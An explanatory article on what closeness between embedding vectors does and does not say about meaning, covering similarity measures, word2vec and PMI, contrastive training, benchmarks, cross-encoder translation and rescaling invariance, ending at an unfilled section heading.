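# Embedding Similarity and Meaning: What Closeness Between Vectors Does and Does Not Guarantee

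## What an embedding is and how closeness is measured

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained neural network uses to represent an item such as a word, a text or an image. The numbers are coordinates, so an embedding with 1,000 numbers is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the distance between any two points in that space can be measured. Engineers and researchers routinely treat that distance as a measure of similarity in meaning, so they take two words to mean similar things if their vectors are close together.

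The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea of representing words as lists of numbers in part to the psychologist Charles Osgood. In 1957 he described words by people's ratings on three scales: how pleasant the thing is, how much emotion it provokes and how much control it exerts. On such scales, "heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "music" is (7.7, 5.6, 6.5). In modern embeddings, training determines the scales as well as the numbers, and most of them correspond to nothing a person could name. In Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick calls the result "a grab bag of stuff".

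### Kinds of embedding

Several kinds of vector in a language model are called embeddings. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores one vector, the token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up this vector whenever the token appears in the input. Each token embedding has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3, according to Quanta Magazine, and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3.

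A token embedding is the same in every sentence, which is a limitation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of someone who walks along a pond and notices a tree along the bank. "Bank" here means the edge of the water, but the model looks up the same vector as it would for a bank that lends money. A model may have 12, 96 or more layers after this lookup, and each layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector at each position. "Bank" therefore ends up with a different vector after a mention of a pond than after a mention of a loan. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal states.

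To predict the next token, the model compares its final internal state with another stored set of vectors, the unembeddings, one for each token it could produce. Each comparison yields a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

An encoder instead turns a whole text into a single vector. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers by default, whether the text is one word or ten pages long. Some encoders accept more than text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that places text, images and audio in a shared space, so a user can compare a photograph directly with a sentence.

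Distances make sense only between vectors in the same embedding space. The coordinates of "dog" in Llama 3 locate it only relative to the other vectors in Llama 3.

### Three measures of closeness

The simplest comparison is the dot product. For two vectors x and y, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

The dot product is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. The length of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of x · x.

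Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the length of the difference between the vectors, ‖x − y‖. Here a smaller number means closer.

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It ranges from 1 when they point the same way, through 0 when they are at right angles, to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of either vector does not change the similarity.

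The three measures can disagree completely. Take a = (1, 1), b = (4, 4) and c = (3, 0).

| Pair | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 8 | 4.24 | **1.00** |
| a and c | 3 | **2.24** | 0.71 |
| b and c | **12** | 4.12 | 0.71 |

Vectors a and b are the closest pair by cosine similarity because they point in exactly the same direction. But they are the farthest apart of the three pairs by Euclidean distance, which makes a and c the closest. Vectors b and c have the largest dot product, mostly because both are long.

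Whether a vector's length should count depends on where the length comes from. Jurafsky and Martin build small vectors by counting how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a given word in Wikipedia. The vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), for "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The dot product of "cherry" with "information" is 40,716, against 19,014 with "digital", which would make "cherry" about twice as close to "information". The gap is almost entirely due to the greater length of the "information" vector, and vectors of this kind tend to be longer for frequent words. The cosine of "cherry" with either word is about 0.018, while the cosine between "digital" and "information" is 0.996.

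Document search had the same problem with long documents, and Kisung You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, traces the popularity of cosine to search systems of the 1970s. He also warns that in modern embeddings a vector's length can carry information, such as how specific a word is, which cosine ignores.

For vectors of length one, the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance stops mattering. Expanding the squared distance gives

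‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(x · y)

If both lengths are 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product is the cosine, so

‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − cos(x, y))

For vectors of length one, distance falls as cosine rises, so ranking neighbours by either measure gives the same order. In the example above, scaling all three vectors to length one puts a and b at (0.707, 0.707) and c at (1, 0). The squared distance from c to a or b is 0.586, which is 2(1 − 0.707).

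OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* makes this point because the company's encoders return vectors of length one by default. Many other encoders do not, and token embeddings and internal states generally don't have length one either. For those vectors, anyone who reports a "nearest neighbour" has to specify the measure used.

### Two claims about closeness and meaning

People who say that embeddings capture meaning may mean that similar things end up close, as when Jurafsky and Martin write that "similar words are near each other in high-dimensional space". They may also mean the converse, that close things are similar, which is an inference from the vectors to the meaning. OpenAI makes this inference when it tells its customers that "small distances suggest high relatedness".

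The claim that similar texts have close vectors does not imply that texts with close vectors are similar, nor does the second claim imply the first. An encoder that returns the same vector for every text puts all similar texts close together, but it also gives a recipe and a tax return the same vector. An encoder that scatters texts so widely that no two are close never puts dissimilar texts close together, but it places paraphrases as far apart as everything else. Showing that close texts are similar requires evidence that texts with different meanings lie apart, which evidence about synonyms cannot provide. Training affects the two claims differently because pulling similar items together is separate from pushing different ones apart.

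Search relies on the assumption that texts with close vectors have similar meanings. A search system converts the query to a vector, finds the stored vectors that score closest, and shows the user the texts behind them. It has no independent check on what those texts mean, so if a text with a different meaning lies near the query, the user gets a wrong result with a high score. The converse assumption, that texts with similar meanings have close vectors, can also fail. In that case, a relevant text lies far from the query and the user never sees it. Anomaly detection, another use on OpenAI's list, depends on the converse assumption. It flags items that lie far from everything else, which is sound only if similar items reliably end up close.

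Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a network represent, rely on closeness even more heavily. They often start with a vector whose meaning is unknown, such as an internal state from the middle of a model. They commonly list the tokens with the nearest vectors and read that list as a description of the unknown vector. They can't check the description by opening a document, as a user can with a search result.

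Similarity is a stronger relation than relatedness. Coffee and cups are related because people drink coffee from cups, but they are not very similar. OpenAI promises only that its embeddings measure relatedness, so a user who needs a text with the same meaning as the query may get one that is merely on the same topic.

### Testing for similar meaning

The usual test is agreement with human ratings. For sentences, the ratings usually come from a semantic textual similarity benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people have scored from 0 (nothing in common) to 5 (the same meaning). *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known one, the STS Benchmark, which has 8,628 pairs from a series of annual contests. The score for each new English pair from 2017 is the average of five ratings by online workers.

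The encoder's score for a pair is the cosine of its two vectors. Human ratings run from 0 to 5 and cosines from −1 to 1, so researchers compare the order of the pairs, using Spearman correlation. They rank the pairs by human score, rank them again by cosine, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A result of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The pairs below, with their scores, illustrate the rating scale in Cer and colleagues' paper. The cosines are invented.

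| Sentence pair | Human score | Cosine | Human rank | Cosine rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird bathes in a sink; a birdie washes in a basin | 5 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| Two boys on a couch play video games; two boys play a video game | 4 | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |
| They flew out of the nest; they flew into the nest | 2 | 0.91 | 3 | 2 |
| A dog runs through snow; a driver races through mud | 0 | 0.85 | 4 | 4 |

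When no ranks are tied, the correlation equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of pairs. Here D is 2 and n is 4, so the correlation is 0.8. The encoder gets this respectable score despite giving a cosine of 0.85 to a pair with nothing in common, because Spearman correlation depends only on order. A good benchmark score is therefore not evidence of what a cosine of 0.85 means.

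Scores have risen considerably. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reported that averaging the vectors from the language model BERT gave a correlation of 54.81 on a scale where 100 is perfect, worse than averaging older word vectors. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 encoders and found that the best averaged 88.8 over ten similarity datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, reached 88.5 when simply asked for ratings.

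Encoders have little room left to improve, at least in English, and it is doubtful how much further gains would mean. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, had people do the same task on samples of 30 to 50 pairs. On the English sets, people scored 83.1 and the best encoder 88.5, but the correlation between annotators was only 0.58 to 0.77. An encoder that beats people at predicting ratings on which people disagree may have learned patterns specific to the dataset. On Arabic, people scored 67.5 and the best encoder only 40.9. *PTEB* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase the test sentences, which lowered the scores of three Qwen3 encoders by four to six points, although a good paraphrase should preserve the meaning.

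The benchmark is also a weak test of whether close things are similar, because its pairs are fixed in advance. A search engine picks the closest of perhaps millions of texts, and a few thousand prepared pairs will contain hardly any such cases.

A more direct test is to take a vector, find its nearest neighbours and check whether they share its sense. In one set of word vectors that Jurafsky and Martin cite, the seven nearest neighbours of "frog" are "frogs", "toad", "lizard" and four scientific names for groups of frogs. This result is impressive but imperfect, since a lizard is not a frog. Words with several senses are a harder case. The Word-in-Context dataset contains pairs of sentences that use the same word, either in the same sense or in different senses. A researcher can check whether a model's internal states for "bank" in two sentences about rivers are closer to each other than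 to its state for "bank" in a sentence about money.

Philosophers and linguists sometimes define synonyms as words that can replace each other in any sentence without changing whether it is true. A similar test for language models replaces one vector with another and measures how much the next-token probabilities change, without needing human judges. If the probabilities hardly change, the two vectors are interchangeable for that model in that context. The words they represent can still have different meanings. Swapping "Tuesday" for "Wednesday" may barely affect a model's next-token predictions, even though the wrong day would cause someone to miss an appointment.

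None of these methods work for vectors that don't correspond to any word or text a person could rate. Researchers can still ask a language model to describe such a vector, then move the vector slightly and ask again. If the description changes from "a small animal" to "a legal document", the first description was weak evidence of what the vector means. A stable description is better evidence, but only if the model also gives different descriptions for vectors that are far apart, because a model that always answered "a small animal" would be stable too.

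## Why training puts things with similar uses close together

The case for reading meaning from vectors starts with what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Zellig Harris defined the distribution of a word as all the environments in which it occurs, and in the 1950s J. R. Firth popularised the idea that a word can be understood from the words that accompany it. Someone who has never seen the word "oolong" can read "a pot of oolong" and "she sipped her oolong" and guess that it is something like tea.

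Training on text can put words that appear in similar contexts close together. According to the distributional hypothesis, such words tend to have similar meanings, but not always. Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" share many contexts despite their opposite meanings.

### How word2vec learns from neighbouring words

The mechanism is easiest to see in word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013. It keeps two vectors for each word. It uses the word vector, w, when the word is the one under study, and the context vector, c, when the word appears near the one under study. The word vectors start as random numbers and the context vectors as zeros. The program then works through a large body of text and pairs each word with the words within a few places on either side. For example, "She drank coffee from a cup" yields pairs such as "coffee" and "cup".

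For each real pair, the program also pairs "coffee" with k words drawn at random, known as negative samples. It estimates the probability that a pair is real from the dot product of the two vectors:

σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

Training raises this estimate for the real pair and lowers it for the random ones. For the word vector, one step is

w ← w + η [ (1 − σ(w · c)) c − Σᵢ σ(w · cᵢ) cᵢ ]

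Here c is the real neighbour's vector, the cᵢ are the random words' vectors, and η is a small step size. The step adds a little of the "cup" vector to the "coffee" vector and subtracts a little of each random word's vector. If the estimate for the real pair is already near 1, the step adds almost none of the "cup" vector.

"Tea" also occurs near "cup", so training pushes its vector in the same direction. The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" end up close because training adds the same context vectors to both. The program doesn't need to compare the two words directly.

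### What the dot products approximate

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what values the dot products approach. The answer is a shifted version of a much older statistic, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

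P(w, c) is the share of all pairs that consist of w and c, while P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain w and c respectively. PMI is positive when w and c occur together more often than they would by chance, negative when they occur together less often, and zero when the two rates are equal.

The table gives invented counts for 300 pairs, with the PMI in brackets (natural logarithms).

| Word | near "cup" | near "road" | near "the" | Total |
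|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 35 (0.56) | 15 (−0.69) | 50 (0) | 100 |
| tea | 20 (0.69) | 5 (−1.10) | 25 (0) | 50 |
| truck | 5 (−1.79) | 70 (0.44) | 75 (0) | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 150 | 300 |

"Coffee" appears in a third of the pairs and "cup" in a fifth, so we would expect them to occur together 20 times by chance. They occur together 35 times, which is 1.75 times as often, so their PMI is the logarithm of 1.75, or 0.56. The most common neighbour of "coffee" is "the", but that pair has a PMI of zero because "the" is just as common around every other word.

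The same counts show where word2vec's dot products come from. Suppose k is 5. The program meets "coffee" and "cup" 35 times as a real pair. It also draws 500 random partners for "coffee", of which a fifth, or about 100, are "cup". The best estimate of the probability that this pair is real is therefore 35/135, or 0.26. The function σ returns 0.26 when the dot product is log(35/100), which is −1.05. That equals the PMI of 0.56 minus log 5. In general, the best value is

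w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The result is exact only if the vectors have enough numbers to set every dot product independently, and in practice they don't. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion possible pairs. With k at 5, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39% when each had 100 numbers and by 7% when each had 1,000. Pairs that never occur can't be matched exactly either, because their PMI is minus infinity. Training therefore only approximates the result, and it gives more weight to frequent pairs.

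Levy and Goldberg also represented words without a neural model, using each word's row of shifted PMI values with negative values set to zero. These rows did slightly better than word2vec on two tests of word similarity, so much of what makes word vectors useful is already present in the co-occurrence counts.

### From related words to similar words

Levy and Goldberg's formula compares a word vector with a context vector. Most users discard the context vectors and compare word vectors with each other, but Levy and Goldberg wrote that they knew of no formal proof that similar words get high dot products.

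Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2018), in *What the Vec?*, filled much of this gap by asking what whole rows of PMI values represent. They treat relatedness as a matter of one value: "coffee" and "cup" are related because their PMI is positive. Similarity depends on the whole row. If one subtracts the row for "tea" from the row for "coffee", the entry for each context word c is

log [ P(c | coffee) / P(c | tea) ]

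where P(c | coffee) is the share of coffee's neighbours that are c. Every entry is zero when the two words have identical contexts. In the table above, the differences are small (−0.13 for "cup" and 0.41 for "road"), and the cosine between the two rows is 0.99. Between "coffee" and "truck" it is −0.80. The table contains no pair of "coffee" with "tea", so the high cosine comes entirely from the neighbours they share.

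Paraphrase extends this to several words. In Allen and colleagues' account, "puppy" would paraphrase "young" and "dog" if it appeared in the same contexts as those two words together. Adding the rows for "young" and "dog" would then give approximately the row for "puppy", as long as the two words occur independently of each other, both overall and around each context word. Otherwise the sum contains an error. For example, the sum of the rows for "hot" and "dog" is a poor guide to the contexts of "hot dog".

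A linear method preserves these sums and differences when it compresses the long rows into short vectors. Word2vec's compression isn't linear, so Allen and colleagues replaced its objective with one that fits PMI by least squares. On a small standard corpus, the relatedness score rose from 0.628 to 0.727 and the similarity score from 0.703 to 0.791, as expected from their theory.

Lists of neighbours also show the distinction between relatedness and similarity. Allen and colleagues cite work by Fatemeh Torabi Asr and others on the word "house". Among other word vectors, the neighbours of its word vector are "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage", which are similar things. Among context vectors, they are "barn", "residence", "estate" and "kitchen", most of which are merely related.

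The theory supports cosine less firmly than it supports PMI. Allen and colleagues found that cosine "has no immediate semantic interpretation", although they partly defend it because the angle between two words' vectors narrows as the words share more of their associations. They found no obvious meaning for Euclidean distance.

Language models learn their token embeddings through a different task, predicting the next token, but the effect is similar. If the same predictions should follow two tokens in the same contexts, training pushes their embeddings in the same direction.

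### Contrastive training and what it encodes

Modern encoders have to assign vectors to whole texts, and almost no text occurs often enough for engineers to count what appears around it. Engineers instead collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Contrastive training then pulls the vectors in each pair together and pushes those of other combinations apart.

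The usual loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For a text x with true partner y, in a batch that also contains the partners of other texts, it is

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, y)) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, yⱼ)) ]

The sum runs over every candidate in the batch, including y. The score s(x, y) is commonly the cosine of the two vectors divided by a small number τ, called the temperature. The expression in brackets is a softmax, so it gives the probability that the encoder assigns to the right partner.

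Suppose τ is 0.1 and a question has a cosine of 0.8 with the right passage and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with three wrong ones. The exponentials are 2,981, 20, 7 and 3, so the right passage gets a probability of 99% and the loss is only 0.01. If the closest wrong passage had a cosine of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the probability would fall to 73% and the loss would rise to 0.32. Wrong passages that already lie close to the question therefore have most of the effect on training. El Assadi and colleagues attribute part of the leading encoders' quality to a deliberate search for such passages, called hard negatives.

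Van den Oord and colleagues also derived what a perfect encoder would learn. One candidate in the batch is the true partner of x and the rest are random draws. The chance that a given candidate is the true one is proportional to

P(y | x) / P(y)

which is how often y accompanies x, divided by how often y turns up at all. The division matters because a passage that is common everywhere may well be in the batch by accident. The best score is the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant, whatever the number of negatives. It is PMI again, with pairs of texts in place of pairs of neighbouring words. If a passage accompanies a certain question in 1 of 100 cases but makes up only 1 in 10,000 passages overall, the pair is 100 times likelier than chance and its ideal score is 4.6 plus the constant.

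*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that InfoNCE learns the ratio only up to an unknown constant multiple. Scores can still rank candidates, but a single score cannot be converted directly into "100 times likelier than chance". Real encoders also only approximate the ideal, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and a vector with a few thousand numbers cannot reproduce every ratio among billions of texts.

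The loss depends on which pairs the engineers supplied and which negatives they chose, not on meaning, so closeness reflects whatever relationship the training pairs share. An encoder trained on question-answer pairs places a question near its answer, although the two do not mean the same thing.

An early speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues shows how much the choice of negatives matters. They trained a model to recognise which snippet of sound came next in a recording, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from the model's vectors. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from a mixture of speakers, including the recording itself. It fell to 57.3% when they excluded the current recording, but returned to 64.6% when they excluded it and took all the negatives from the same speaker. This is probably because, when the only alternatives come from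 other speakers, a model can often find the right snippet by recognising the voice, so it learns less about the sounds.

### How well closeness matches human judgement

The method works well with suitable pairs. As the previous section reported, the best encoder in El Assadi and colleagues' comparison reached an average correlation of 88.8 with human similarity ratings. However, three of the highest scores, between 88.5 and 88.8, are not independent successes, because they belong to two Qwen3 encoders and Octen-8B, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder, according to *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026).

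Other encoders show that success at one kind of closeness does not carry over to another. In El Assadi and colleagues' comparison, Salesforce's SFR-2 scored highest at grouping documents by topic and at classifying them, but reached only 77.9 on similarity ratings. *TextME* (2026) reports that CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, averages 68.3 on six similarity datasets, against 90.4 for a Qwen3 encoder with four billion parameters. The models also differ in size and design, so the choice of training pairs probably explains only part of the gap.

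Searching by closeness finds documents that resemble the query, but the document a person needs may not resemble it. El Assadi and colleagues tested a strong encoder on BEIR, a set of ordinary search tasks, and on BRIGHT, where finding the right document takes reasoning. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how near the top it put the right documents. The encoder scored 63.1 on BEIR, and having a language model reorder its results did not help. On BRIGHT it scored 22.3, and reordering raised the score to 35.1.

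Token embeddings inside language models also match human judgement to a degree, although they aren't trained on similarity ratings. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compares them with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale. The comparison uses 28 of the scales and 301 words that are single tokens in the models.

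They turned each scale into a direction in the embedding space. For kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms with roughly that contrast, subtracted one token embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to length one and averaged them. They then used the cosine between a word's embedding and this direction as the word's rating. In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the correlation between these ratings and the human ones ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. These correlations are well above chance, but one of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in people's answers.

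The scales also overlap in similar ways for people and for models. People who call something soft tend to call it kind, and the directions for such scales tend to have a positive cosine. Across all pairs of scales in the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine between two directions correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the scales were linked in the survey. Three dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, whereas three out of 28 unrelated scales would capture about 11%. The first dimension ran from bad to good, much like Osgood's scale of pleasantness. The second was closer to vividness than to the strength or control that psychologists usually find.

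Kozlowski and colleagues then changed the embeddings to test whether these overlaps affect a model's output. For example, they moved the embedding of "winter" toward "beautiful" by 35% of its length and restored its original length. They prompted the model to choose whether "winter" was associated more with "kind" or with "cruel", and the change shifted its answers toward "kind". Across all pairs of scales, the side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, with one billion parameters, it averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern with smaller effects, and so did Llama and Qwen models, though the relationships were somewhat weaker.

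Part of this follows from geometry. Moving a vector a distance t along one direction moves it t times the cosine along any other, so a step of 35% toward "beautiful" is also a step of about 10% toward any direction at a cosine of 0.3. The model's answers shifted accordingly, which geometry alone does not guarantee, so these cosines describe something the model uses. Engineers who steer one trait should therefore expect to change traits with nearby directions too. When the researchers removed the overlaps with a transformation that evens out the directions, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%.

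### Translating between encoders

PMI is a property of the data, so if encoders' scores approximate it, two encoders trained on similar data should produce similar scores. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) uses this reasoning to argue that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. It sums up the aim of contrastive training as "find an embedding in which similarity equals PMI". The derivation assumes an idealised world in which each observation, such as an image or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one underlying event.

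Applying the same rotation to every vector an encoder produces leaves all the dot products and the training loss unchanged, so two encoders can agree on every distance and still give the same sentence completely different coordinates. If they do agree on distances, it should be possible to find the rotation, or something like it, that maps one space onto the other.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed this without any matching examples. They took a million vectors from each of two encoders, computed from different passages, so that no text appeared in both sets. Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks that carry vectors from each space into a common one and out again. Three requirements guide the training:

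- A second network must be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector that goes to the other space and back must return close to where it started.
- The dot products between vectors must stay roughly the same after translation.

To test the result, they translated a text's vector and checked whether its nearest neighbour among 8,192 vectors in the target space belonged to the same text. Between encoders built on different base networks, it did for 82% to 100% of texts, compared with 0% without translation. In one pair of encoders, dropping the requirement on dot products cut the success rate from 91% to zero, so the method depends on shared distances. The test shows little for encoders built on the same base network, BERT, because their vectors already matched in at least 99% of cases without translation.

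Average cosine was a much poorer indicator of success. When vec2vec translated vectors from an encoder called Granite to one called GTE, the results had an average cosine of 0.87 with the correct targets, and vec2vec found the right text 95% of the time. A rival method reached an average cosine of 0.85 but almost never found the right text. Even unrelated texts evidently have high cosines in GTE's space.

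The shared geometry is also weaker for unfamiliar text. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, the success rate ranged from 1% to 60% between encoders with different base networks, and from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP. Training was unstable, so these figures come from the best of several runs. Still, the translated vectors kept enough content to be a security risk. For some pairs of encoders, the researchers used only the vectors to recover information about as many as 80% of 50 sampled company emails.

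For models that handle both images and text, the translation can be very simple. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, did use matching examples. They gave two models the same images and looked for a single rotation or reflection that would align the resulting vectors. After they subtracted each model's average vector, one such map worked well, and it also aligned the text vectors, which they had not used to find it. Similarities between images and texts agreed closely across versions of CLIP, while similarities between two images agreed less. This is expected if closeness reflects the training pairs, since CLIP is trained by comparing images with captions, never with other images.

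Agreement between encoders is weaker evidence about meaning than it may seem. Encoders learn from overlapping text with similar losses, so they can share the same mistakes. If two encoders both place "hot" next to "cold", vec2vec will still translate between them. Common measures of agreement also pick up similarities that don't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on one such measure and found that untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612.

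According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected several measures for the similarity that large models show by chance. After the correction, the apparent trend toward a common overall geometry largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Someone who replaces one good encoder with another can therefore expect many of the same search results, but has no reason to expect the same scores.

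## How cosine can change while the model's output stays the same

A model's training objective usually depends on dot products between certain pairs of vectors, but users compute cosines between different pairs. For example, word2vec's objective depends on the dot product of a word vector with a context vector, but most users compare word vectors with each other. Two versions of a model can make exactly the same predictions and still give very different cosines for the pairs that users compare.

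### Rescaling a recommender system

A streaming service's recommender system might store a vector for each user and film, and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose a user's vector is (3, 1) and two films' vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the predictions are 4 and 2. If an engineer doubles the first number in every film vector and halves it in every user vector, the predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the two films rises from 0 to 0.6. Doing this to the second number instead lowers the cosine from 0 to −0.6.

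| Version | User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Predictions | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| First number rescaled | (1.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0.6 |
| Second number rescaled | (3, 0.5) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 4 and 2 | −0.6 |

Anyone who reads cosine as similarity would call these films unrelated, similar or opposed, depending on which version they happened to have.

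Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derived the general result. Their data is a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model consists of two matrices, A and B, each with a row of k numbers for every item. The rows of B are the item embeddings. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items that the user has consumed, so XA holds all the user embeddings and XABᵀ all the predictions. Now let D be a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each of the k positions by its own nonzero factor. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives

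(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

D cancels in the predictions, so they stay the same. D remains in the dot products between items, which are the entries of BD⁻²Bᵀ, and dividing by the vectors' lengths to get cosines doesn't remove it.

Whether training leaves D free depends on the objective. The first of two common objectives that Steck and colleagues analysed is

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term measures the prediction error, and the second is a penalty of strength λ that discourages the model from fitting noise. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ, so every choice of D gives the same loss, and training could end at any D.

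The consequences are most striking when k equals the number of items, known as the full-rank case. A standard decomposition writes X as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries σᵢ and V is a square matrix whose rows all have length one and are at right angles to each other. The best product is then

ABᵀ = V S Vᵀ

where S is diagonal with entries 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²). One way to split this product is A = VS and B = V. The item embeddings are then the rows of V, so every pair of different items has a cosine of exactly zero. The model still makes the best predictions its objective allows, but according to the cosines no film resembles any other. Another split, A = V and B = VS, generally gives nonzero cosines between items. It also makes the cosine between any two users equal to the cosine between their rows in the raw data, as if nobody had trained a model at all.

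Most embeddings have far fewer numbers than there are items, so Steck and colleagues also simulated this more ordinary case. They generated data for 20,000 users and 1,000 items in 5 clusters, with each user choosing items based on their popularity and the user's preference for certain clusters. Items in the same cluster ought to count as similar, so the cosines could be checked against the clusters. The researchers trained embeddings of 50 numbers, rescaled them in three ways and plotted the cosines between items each time. The plots differed greatly, although none of the rescalings was extreme. The researchers judged the plots by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the clusters, so the simulation shows that D matters but not how often it would mislead someone.

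The second objective penalises the user and item embeddings separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Rescaling now changes the loss. In the film example, the squares of all the numbers add up to 14 in the original version, 13.25 in the next and 19.25 in the last, so the penalty is lowest for the version with a cosine of 0.6. In general, the solution is unique except for rotations and reflections, which don't change cosines.

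Even a unique cosine may not be a good measure of similarity. The penalty produces 0.6 because that version has the smallest numbers overall, which has little to do with what the films are about. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second objective gives the best similarities. They also cite experiments in which the first objective predicted unseen data better, so an engineer who chooses the model that predicts better may get the one with arbitrary cosines.

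"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" suggests several remedies. Engineers can train the model on cosines directly. They can also compare users by their rows of XABᵀ, the model's predictions, which do not depend on D. Finally, they can correct for popularity before or during training, because dividing by a vector's length afterwards may be too late.

### The same freedom in word embeddings

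Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, had already made a more general version of this argument. The objectives of word2vec and of GloVe, another program for learning word vectors, depend only on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo) therefore leaves the objective unchanged, provided the context vectors are multiplied by a compensating matrix. An invertible matrix can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, but only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale are sure to preserve every cosine. For vectors with d numbers, this leaves d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines, or 45,149 when d is 300.

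Levy and Goldberg's formula doesn't determine the dot product of two word vectors, which helps explain why they knew of no proof that similar words get high dot products.

Carrington and colleagues tested how much rescaling could change a benchmark score. They took trained vectors of 300 numbers and searched for a multiplier for each position that would bring the cosines closer to human ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlations before and after rescaling on two sets of word pairs.

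| Test set | Vectors | As trained | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | GloVe | 0.601 | 0.679 |
| WordSim-353 | word2vec | 0.700 | 0.797 |
| SimLex-999 | GloVe | 0.371 | 0.560 |
| SimLex-999 | word2vec | 0.441 | 0.583 |

Much of the gain from rescaling may not carry over to other words, because the researchers fitted 300 multipliers to the same pairs they tested on, and WordSim-353 has only 353 pairs. Still, the experiment shows that two equally good solutions to the training problem can have very different benchmark scores. When one kind of word vector beats another by a few points, the cause may be the coordinates that training happened to reach.

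However, when Carrington and colleagues applied 1,000 random matrices of each kind to the GloVe vectors, the original score was near the top of the range, so training seems to find better coordinates than chance would. The comparison somewhat overstates the original vectors' advantage, because a random multiplier close to zero practically deletes a position.

### Language models and linear identifiability

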